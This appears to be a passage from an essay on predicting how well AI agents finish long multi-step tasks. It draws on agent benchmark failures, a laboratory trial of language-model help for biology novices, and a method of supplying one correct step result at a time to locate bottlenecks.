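Written reasoning isn't always enough for long tasks. Most of the models in *OSWorld 2.0* ran with reasoning on, the strongest ones at the highest setting, and they generally carried out individual actions well. But they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and submitted work without checking it. In one purchasing task, a new message overrode an earlier rule while the model was reading another request, and a later correction changed the budget and the supplier rules again. A model that writes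 down the original rule correctly can still fail if it never updates what it wrote. Across the models, attempts to recover from and repair mistakes made up less than 7% of activity.

Ma and colleagues tried to supply this missing step from outside the model. In their system, a manager keeps a list of what is done and what remains, and assigns one subtask at a time. An executor carries out the subtask without seeing the earlier history, and an auditor inspects the result before the manager updates the list. Qwen 3.7-Plus played all three roles. Its completion rate on WeaveBench was 80.7%, compared with 51.8% in an ordinary agent program.

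The model could evidently do many of the subtasks in work it had previously failed to finish. But besides tracking progress, the system gives the model another try when an audit finds a mistake, so part of the gain may come from retries.

### Improvement away from the obstacle

Progress on many steps adds little to end-to-end success if the hardest steps stay as hard as before. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example. This laboratory trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks, three of which made up the core sequence.

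The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers monitored, but only 4 of its 77 members (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

| Core task | Expected, internet only | Observed, internet only | Expected, with models | Observed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
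| Harder task A | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Harder task B | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The expected rates are the assumptions that Hong and colleagues used to plan the trial. The observed rates for tasks A and B were calculated from the differences and ratios they published. For cell culture, the expected rate was about right in the internet group and too low in the other group. The expected rates were far too high for the two harder tasks, and so for the whole sequence. In a separate forecasting study, experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated completion, predicting 12% without models and 27% with them.

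Language models seemed to help most clearly with cell culture. Participants had to pass that task before they could attempt task B, so extra successes in cell culture could raise the completion rate only if those people also passed the two harder tasks. The group with language models did slightly worse on task A, and the final stage of that task was the only stage out of 22 where the group was behind.

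The trial had only nine completions in total, so it can't rule out a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. The language-model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models could have cut completion by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

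After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a reduction of about a quarter. For the core sequence, their estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the typical-task estimate would predict a 2.9-fold increase for the sequence, which is unlikely because it lies above that interval.

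The trial compared people with and without access to models from mid-2025, not smaller models with larger ones, and later models may help more with the harder tasks. Participants also did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous procedure. Even so, the results are a reason not to forecast completion from average progress. Forecasters can instead check how much success rates have improved on the tasks where those rates are lowest.

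### Supplying one correct result at a time

Step success rates alone don't show how much improving one step would raise success on the whole task. To measure this, a tester can give the model the correct result of one step, let it do the rest, and compare end-to-end success with and without that help. Repeating this for every step shows which steps limit the model's overall success.

In the bug example, suppose the steps are independent, with the diagnosis at 20% and each of the nine routine steps at 99%. The model then fixes 18% of bugs unaided. It fixes 91% when the tester supplies the correct diagnosis, but still about 18% when the tester supplies the result of any single routine step. Fifty attempts under each condition would be enough to show the difference between working unaided and having the diagnosis, with about 9 and 46 expected successes respectively.

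The success rate with one step supplied is also a ceiling for forecasts based on progress at that step alone, because it shows how well the model would do if that step became perfect and nothing else changed. In the earlier example with a fast and a slow step, measuring these ceilings shows the second limit well before it becomes the main constraint.

| Relative model size | No help | Fast step supplied | Slow step supplied |
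|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 27% | 73% | 37% |
| 100 | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 92% | 99.9% |

With the smallest model, supplying the fast step raises success from almost nothing to 61%. This confirms that the fast step is the main obstacle, but nearly four in ten attempts still fail once it is supplied. At size 10, success with the fast step supplied is still only 73%, so the slow step is improving slowly. By size 100, supplying the slow step helps more than supplying the fast one, so a developer who had tested only a small model would be working on the wrong step.

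This test shows more than the labels in *OSWorld 2.0*. A "blocked" label means that a model reached a challenge and failed because of it, but the model might have failed later anyway. Supplying the correct result for that challenge shows whether the model would have finished the task.

A tester who supplies the correct result for one step at a time can miss steps that fail together. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time and the rest of the task never fails. If the two steps are independent, end-to-end success is 25%, and supplying either result raises it to 50%. If they always fail on the same attempts, success is 50%, and supplying either result changes nothing because the other step still fails. The tester has to supply both to raise it to 100%. When no single step seems to matter, the tester should supply results in pairs. A task with ten steps has 45 pairs, so it makes sense to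 begin with the steps that have the lowest success rates.

The supplied result must also contain only what the step itself would produce. If a tester gives the model a diagnosis written by the person who fixed the bug, it may describe the edit as well as the cause, which would raise success by more than a correct diagnosis alone. Similarly, in a two-hop question, replacing "the author of *Dune*" with "Frank Herbert" supplies the first fact but also removes the need to combine the two facts. To supply only the fact, a tester can add the sentence "Frank Herbert wrote *Dune*" and leave the question unchanged.

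A tester can also give the model the results of all the listed steps at once. If the model still fails often, the list is incomplete. The missing step may be combining the results, noticing that a requirement has changed or handing in the finished work.
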